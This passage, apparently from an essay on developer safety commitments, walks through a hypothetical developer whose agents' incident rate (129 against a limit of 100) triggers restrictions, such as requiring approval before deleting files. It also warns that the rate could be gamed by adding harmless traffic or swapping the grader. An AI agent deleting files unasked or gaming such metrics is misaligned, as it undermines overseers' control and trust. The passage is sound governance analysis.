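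A promise can also require the developer to act before it has finished explaining why the limit was crossed. The invented developer would then have to restrict its agents as soon as it confirmed the rate of 129, for example by making them ask before deleting files. If a rollout later showed 172 incidents with the old model and 129 with the new one, the developer would have good reason to keep the new model. It would still have to keep the restrictions until the crude rate could stay below 100 without them. It would have to measure that rate with the original grader and could not lower it by adding harmless traffic.
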